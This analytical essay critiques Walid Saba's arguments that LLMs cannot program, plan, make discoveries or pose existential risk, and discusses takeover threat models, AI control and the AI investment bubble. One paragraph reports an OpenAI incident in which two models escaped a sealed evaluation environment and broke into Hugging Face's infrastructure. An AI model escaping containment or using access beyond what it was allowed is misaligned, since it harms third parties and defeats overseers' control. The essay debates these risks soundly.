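The remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6, the last one before 0. Each remainder is a whole number smaller than the one before and never below 0, so the process must end, whichever two positive numbers it starts with. One can also prove that the answer is right, because any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 12, which is 48 − 2 × 18, and any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. Each step therefore preserves the common divisors. These proofs cover infinitely many inputs without anyone running the program, so Saba's first step, that the AI has to execute A, is a mistake.

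Even when the AI relies on tests, it can avoid the regress by setting a time limit. If T1 runs A for at most a minute and reports a failure if A hasn't finished, T1 always finishes, and no T2 is needed to check that it will. The AI will sometimes reject a correct program for being slow, and passing a test doesn't prove that a program is correct, but programmers already accept both problems.

Others have drawn more careful conclusions from the same mathematics. In *Why AI Won't Solve the Software Problem*, Maletic uses the halting problem to explain why software cannot "in general" be made perfectly correct. In a June 2026 essay, *Creativistic Philosophy*, Keller argues that no universal algorithm exists, because no algorithm can list all the computable functions that always give an answer. A fixed automatic programmer may therefore inevitably fail on some problems. But human programmers also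 fail on some problems, and an automatic one would only have to match their work to replace them.

Saba's argument applies equally to human testers. A person who writes A and tests it with T1 faces the same regress, and if the regress made programming impossible, there would be no software. Saba replies that people have intuition, which he compares to "Turing's Oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, including whether any given program will stop. There is no sign that people have this ability. Programmers release software that freezes, and they usually learn of the fault from users.

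Saba's answers for the Institute for Experiential AI in April 2024 suggest that his real argument was about intuition all along. He wrote that AI can never produce a novel solution to a novel problem from scratch, unless we one day build an AI with intuition and true creativity. If the halting problem were the obstacle, an AI with intuition would face it too, unless its intuition were an oracle in the technical sense. The exception also reduces his "never" to a claim about current AI. In 2022, according to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), Saba had himself questioned the use of "never" in a book that argued strong AI was impossible.

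### What happened by 2026

That April, Saba answered a question about where language models for mathematical reasoning would be in two to five years. He called the idea that LLMs could eventually contribute to scientific discovery "science fiction", though he said this was his opinion. He thought AI could help programmers only by retrieving and combining existing components.

In May 2025, a little over a year later, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs propose changes to a program and a second program scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen had published a method in 1969 that multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Like Strassen's method, the new one can be applied repeatedly to multiply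 larger matrices. DeepMind reported this small saving as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

Mathematical reasoning also improved quickly. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a silver medal. A year later, experimental LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold. Solving Olympiad problems is not scientific discovery, because the people who set them already know the solutions, but a contestant can't simply look up the answers.

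Keller observed in June 2026 that AI "coding agents" were doing more and more computer programming. Saba could reply that much of this work is not novel, since most programs resemble earlier ones. That reply would be harder to make about the sorting routines that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2023, the year before Saba gave his answers. DeepMind's AlphaDev, a neural network but not an LLM, built them one instruction at a time. Some were shorter than the best human-written routines, so there was no existing routine to retrieve. Developers added the new routines to a widely used library for the programming language C++.

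Saba might say that the machines only recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians often do this too, and he gives no test for telling recombination from creativity. In one answer he asks for machines that can "experience a Eureka" moment. If creativity requires such an experience, no proof or program could show that a machine is creative. But then the requirement is no basis for predicting which discoveries machines can make, and his prediction about discoveries was wrong.

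The evidence better supports Saba's wider view of how to build AI, if his thesis is that reliable AI needs symbolic components. He told the Northeastern audience that AGI would need a "modular society of mind", a collection of specialised modules that is hybrid as a whole although no single module is. An LLM working with a proof checker looks rather like that. AlphaProof wrote its Olympiad proofs for Lean, a proof checker that is symbolic in the way Saba recommends, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit rules. Even in 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 could correct 41 of 50 failed block plans when a checking program pointed out its errors.

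But a checker can only reject bad proofs. The good ones came from the system built around the neural network, which Saba had thought incapable of novelty. The planning results are an even bigger problem for his argument, because those models had no access to a checker while they worked.

In all these successes, someone can check the result. AlphaEvolve could try many versions of a program because a second program scored each one, and a validation program can check whether a plan reaches its goal. Much of the work people do is more open-ended and has no such test. A company may generate a program in an afternoon but still need months to decide what the program should do, who is responsible for it and how the staff will use it.

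This is a better case for caution about AGI than Saba's 2024 case, since AGI in his sense must also cover open-ended work. It is also nearly the opposite of his. He chose planning and programming as the areas where LLMs were bound to fail, but a computer can check much of the work in both.

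## What he says about AI takeover and extinction

Planning is also central to Saba's argument that AI poses no existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, he calls talk of such a threat science fiction, "and bad science fiction for that matter". The essay, also on BLOG@CACM, is undated, but he wrote it after GPT-4's release and cites work from 2023.

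Saba tells a story about "Aunt Edna", the philosopher Jerry Fodor's name for an ordinary person with common sense. A smart speaker frightens her until she realises that it only matches sounds to set actions. Then she hears on the news that superintelligent AI threatens humanity, and this time Saba can't calm her, because scientists and politicians share her fear. He mocks the "god fathers" of the technology without naming anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which many well-known researchers signed in May 2023, is the kind of warning he means. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

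### Could an LLM carry out a harmful plan?

Saba uses "dangerous" in a narrow sense. Hurricanes cause harm, and people cause harm with knives or nuclear energy, but he calls something dangerous only if it can itself decide to do harm. That takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and he says that LLMs have none. He then argues that even an LLM with a harmful goal could not achieve it:

1. To achieve its goal, a system needs a plan made up of smaller goals.
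2. Before it moves on to the second of these, it has to know that it has achieved the first.
3. To know that, it has to know what has become true as a result of its actions.
4. An LLM cannot tell what is true.
5. An LLM therefore cannot carry out the plan.

He concludes that LLMs "can never be harmful" on their own, though people may come to harm by believing them.

Step 4 is most plausible for an LLM that only produces text. If such a model recommends opening a door, it gets no information about whether anyone opened it. But developers now also run LLMs as agents, where a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results as text. An agent that tries a password gets a message showing whether it worked. The agent has to interpret that message correctly, but it doesn't need a general ability to tell truth from falsehood.

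In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that directly tests Saba's argument. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that two of the company's models escaped from a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Riemer and Peter are hardly alarmists, since they wrote the article to dispute Altman's claim about the singularity. The models had to escape before they could break into Hugging Face, so they completed one step and went on to the next, which Saba had argued an LLM could not do. The incident doesn't show that the models intended harm, and it came nowhere near causing human extinction.

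Saba could still say that the models had no real desires or intentions, but a chess program can trap and take a player's queen without being conscious of anything. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, replying to another sceptic, points out that AI safety researchers commonly warn against projecting human psychology onto machines. Many of them worry because a superintelligent system might work so differently from a human mind that nobody could predict what it would do.

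Saba's definition also excludes the common worry that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. He would class that as human misuse, like a stabbing, but the 2023 statement concerns extinction from AI in general and does not specify that the machine must want it.

### Why he does not think AGI is impossible

In December 2022 Saba reviewed *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by Jobst Landgrebe, founder of the German AI company Cognotekt, and the philosopher Barry Smith. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* presents the book as an answer to Elon Musk, who said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years on its way to becoming "an immortal dictator".

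Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI at or above the human level is impossible for mathematical reasons. In their view, engineers can build only what mathematics can model, and no known mathematics can model a mind. A mind keeps changing, and it affects the surroundings that in turn affect it. Self-driving cars raise a similar problem, because engineers can train them on recordings of today's traffic, but once many of them are on the road, they may change how traffic behaves and make the recordings a poor guide. In a conversation, too, each reply changes the context for the next.

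In his review, Saba calls this perhaps the strongest argument against strong AI, another name for AGI. He is even more pessimistic about chatbots than Landgrebe and Smith are. They accept that chatbots can work on narrow subjects, where replies are fairly predictable, but Saba thinks narrowing the subject doesn't help anyone predict what a person will say next. However, a chatbot can answer a remark without having predicted it, just as a shop assistant can answer a customer's question without knowing it in advance.

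Saba nevertheless rejects the book's conclusion. He objects that "never" is a very long time, and that someone may yet discover the mathematics that minds require. He cites Immanuel Kant's view that everything in nature follows rules, even if we don't always know them.

He also objects that people can build systems they can't model. A program in LISP, a programming language long used in AI, can change its own behaviour while it runs. Saba says the halting problem prevents mathematics from modelling such programs, yet computers run them. His claim about mathematics is too strong, since the rules of LISP determine every step exactly, though nobody has a general method for predicting what all such programs will eventually do. His main point still holds because people can build a system without such a method, just as they bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

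The LISP example also undermines his 2024 argument that the halting problem makes automatic programming impossible. If people can build programs whose behaviour no general method can predict, an automatic programmer could be such a program.

Saba doesn't believe that AGI is impossible. In his April 2024 answers for the Institute for Experiential AI, he said he expected people to use many kinds of formal logic to build "true AGI".

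His second objection lends some support to worries about uncontrollable AI. The book, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, is reassuring only if nobody can build the frightening machine. If people can build a mind they can't model, they may be unable to foresee what it will do. Saba already considers LLMs "hopelessly unexplainable". But unpredictability alone doesn't make a system dangerous. People may be unable to predict what a self-modifying program on a disconnected laptop will do next, but they can still switch the laptop off. To threaten humanity, a system would also need great capabilities and aims that conflict with ours, and Saba's objection gives no reason to expect either.

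### Greed, ignorance and the bubble

At the same Northeastern event in April 2024, someone asked Saba about Musk's prediction that AI would surpass all human intelligence in five years and the investor Vinod Khosla's prediction that it would take over "80% of 80%" of existing jobs within ten. Saba blamed the hype on greed and on newcomers who did not fully understand the technology. He said that $50 billion had gone into AI in the past few years and only $3 billion had come out. He predicted that a bubble would soon burst and feared another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse.

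The figures probably come from a presentation by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In *The unsustainability of the AI Bubble*, Bjarnason quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the presentation, according to which the AI industry spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips in one year and brought in $3 billion in revenue. If this was Saba's source, he understated the spending, because the $50 billion covered only one year of chip purchases. But comparing the price of the chips with a single year's revenue makes the investment look worse than it is, since buyers can use the chips for several years.

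Sequoia's *AI's $200B Question* allows for this. It starts from the same $50 billion in chips and assumes that running them costs about as much again, for a total of $100 billion. To keep half their revenue as margin, the companies using the chips need to earn $200 billion over the chips' lifetime. Cahn raised the figure to $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026 (*AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn 2026). He puts the total revenue required since the launch of ChatGPT at $3 trillion.

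So investors did not pull back soon after Saba's warning, and more than two years later the AI winter had not come. Cahn links his latest increase to capital spending that sped up again in the first half of 2026. That September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the AI company Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

A crash may still come, but it wouldn't show that Saba was right about the technology. He expects an AI winter because he thinks LLMs will disappoint people. Investors can also lose money on technology that works if they pay too much for it or build too much of it, as many did with railways and the early internet.

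### From "not near" to "no risk"

Saba offered greed as an explanation for optimistic forecasts, but not for warnings about extinction. In the Aunt Edna essay, he suggests that the scientists who warn of it don't know enough about beliefs, desires and intentions. Others have since accused AI companies of using fear as marketing.

That accusation came up in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His post came weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale, and many people took it for either a blunder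 or calculated marketing.

According to Fortune (2026), the argument was not obviously new. Jan Leike published a nearly identical post when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and it drew 6.1 million views. Fortune says Coxon drew a stronger reaction partly because of the recent break-in at Hugging Face.

A commercial motive is a good reason to check a warning independently, but it doesn't make the warning false. Neither greed nor ignorance of the technology is a good explanation for Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and he won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks.

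Saba also dismisses the risk because, he says, we are "light years" from a superintelligence that could harm us. Newport makes a similar point in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He imagines a scientist who is convinced that we will soon bring dinosaurs back to life. Colleagues would ask why, and would laugh if the scientist had no specific answer. They would be right to ask, but if companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on reviving dinosaurs, the colleagues would probably also want to discuss how to contain the animals before any existed.

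Doubts about when AGI will arrive count most against confident, short-term predictions. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads two works from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Anyone who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive by then should reject that prediction.

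Dismissing the risk altogether takes much more confidence. If someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, far more than anyone would accept when boarding an aeroplane. To lower the risk to one in a million while keeping the 10%, they would have to put the chance of AGI at one in 100,000. These inputs are only illustrations, and Axios notes that a researcher's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Saba can reasonably complain that such estimates have little science behind them, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to justify a figure close to zero, especially for someone whose predictions about planning and scientific discovery failed within a few years.

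His argument also has little bearing on later systems, including the ones he wants to build. He claims that an LLM can't carry out a harmful plan because it can't tell whether it has achieved each step. If he succeeded in building the kind of symbolic system he recommends, it would keep explicit statements about the world and update them after every action, so it would lack the limitation that he says keeps us safe.

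### Present harms and unexplainable systems

Some critics accept that AI could be dangerous but think extinction gets too much attention. A writer in Noema argues that concern about a rogue superintelligence may distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* similarly warns that frightening stories could drown out more sober public debate. These arguments are about priorities, and they could be right even if the long-term risk is real. The Noema writer also thinks work on present problems can help reduce existential risks.

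Saba doesn't make this argument in the Aunt Edna essay. He mentions that LLMs produce biased, toxic and false text, but he ends by telling his aunt to sleep well because "all is OK".

Saba is less relaxed in his 2024 essay for BLOG@CACM, where he criticises the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He quotes LeCun as saying that explainability is "not necessary" and that requiring it can be counterproductive. Saba asks whether it would really be unproductive to require an explanation when a system refuses an applicant or decides to fire a nuclear missile.

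The applicant could use an explanation to challenge the decision, but an explanation would help the missile's victims much less. Even a launch system made of perfectly readable rules could respond to a false radar alarm, so people would need time to review its decision before the launch.

The missile example also fits badly with Saba's claim that a machine without beliefs, desires and intentions is harmless on its own. A neural network in control of nuclear weapons could start a war without wanting anything. Saba could blame the people who gave it control, but the war would be just as catastrophic.
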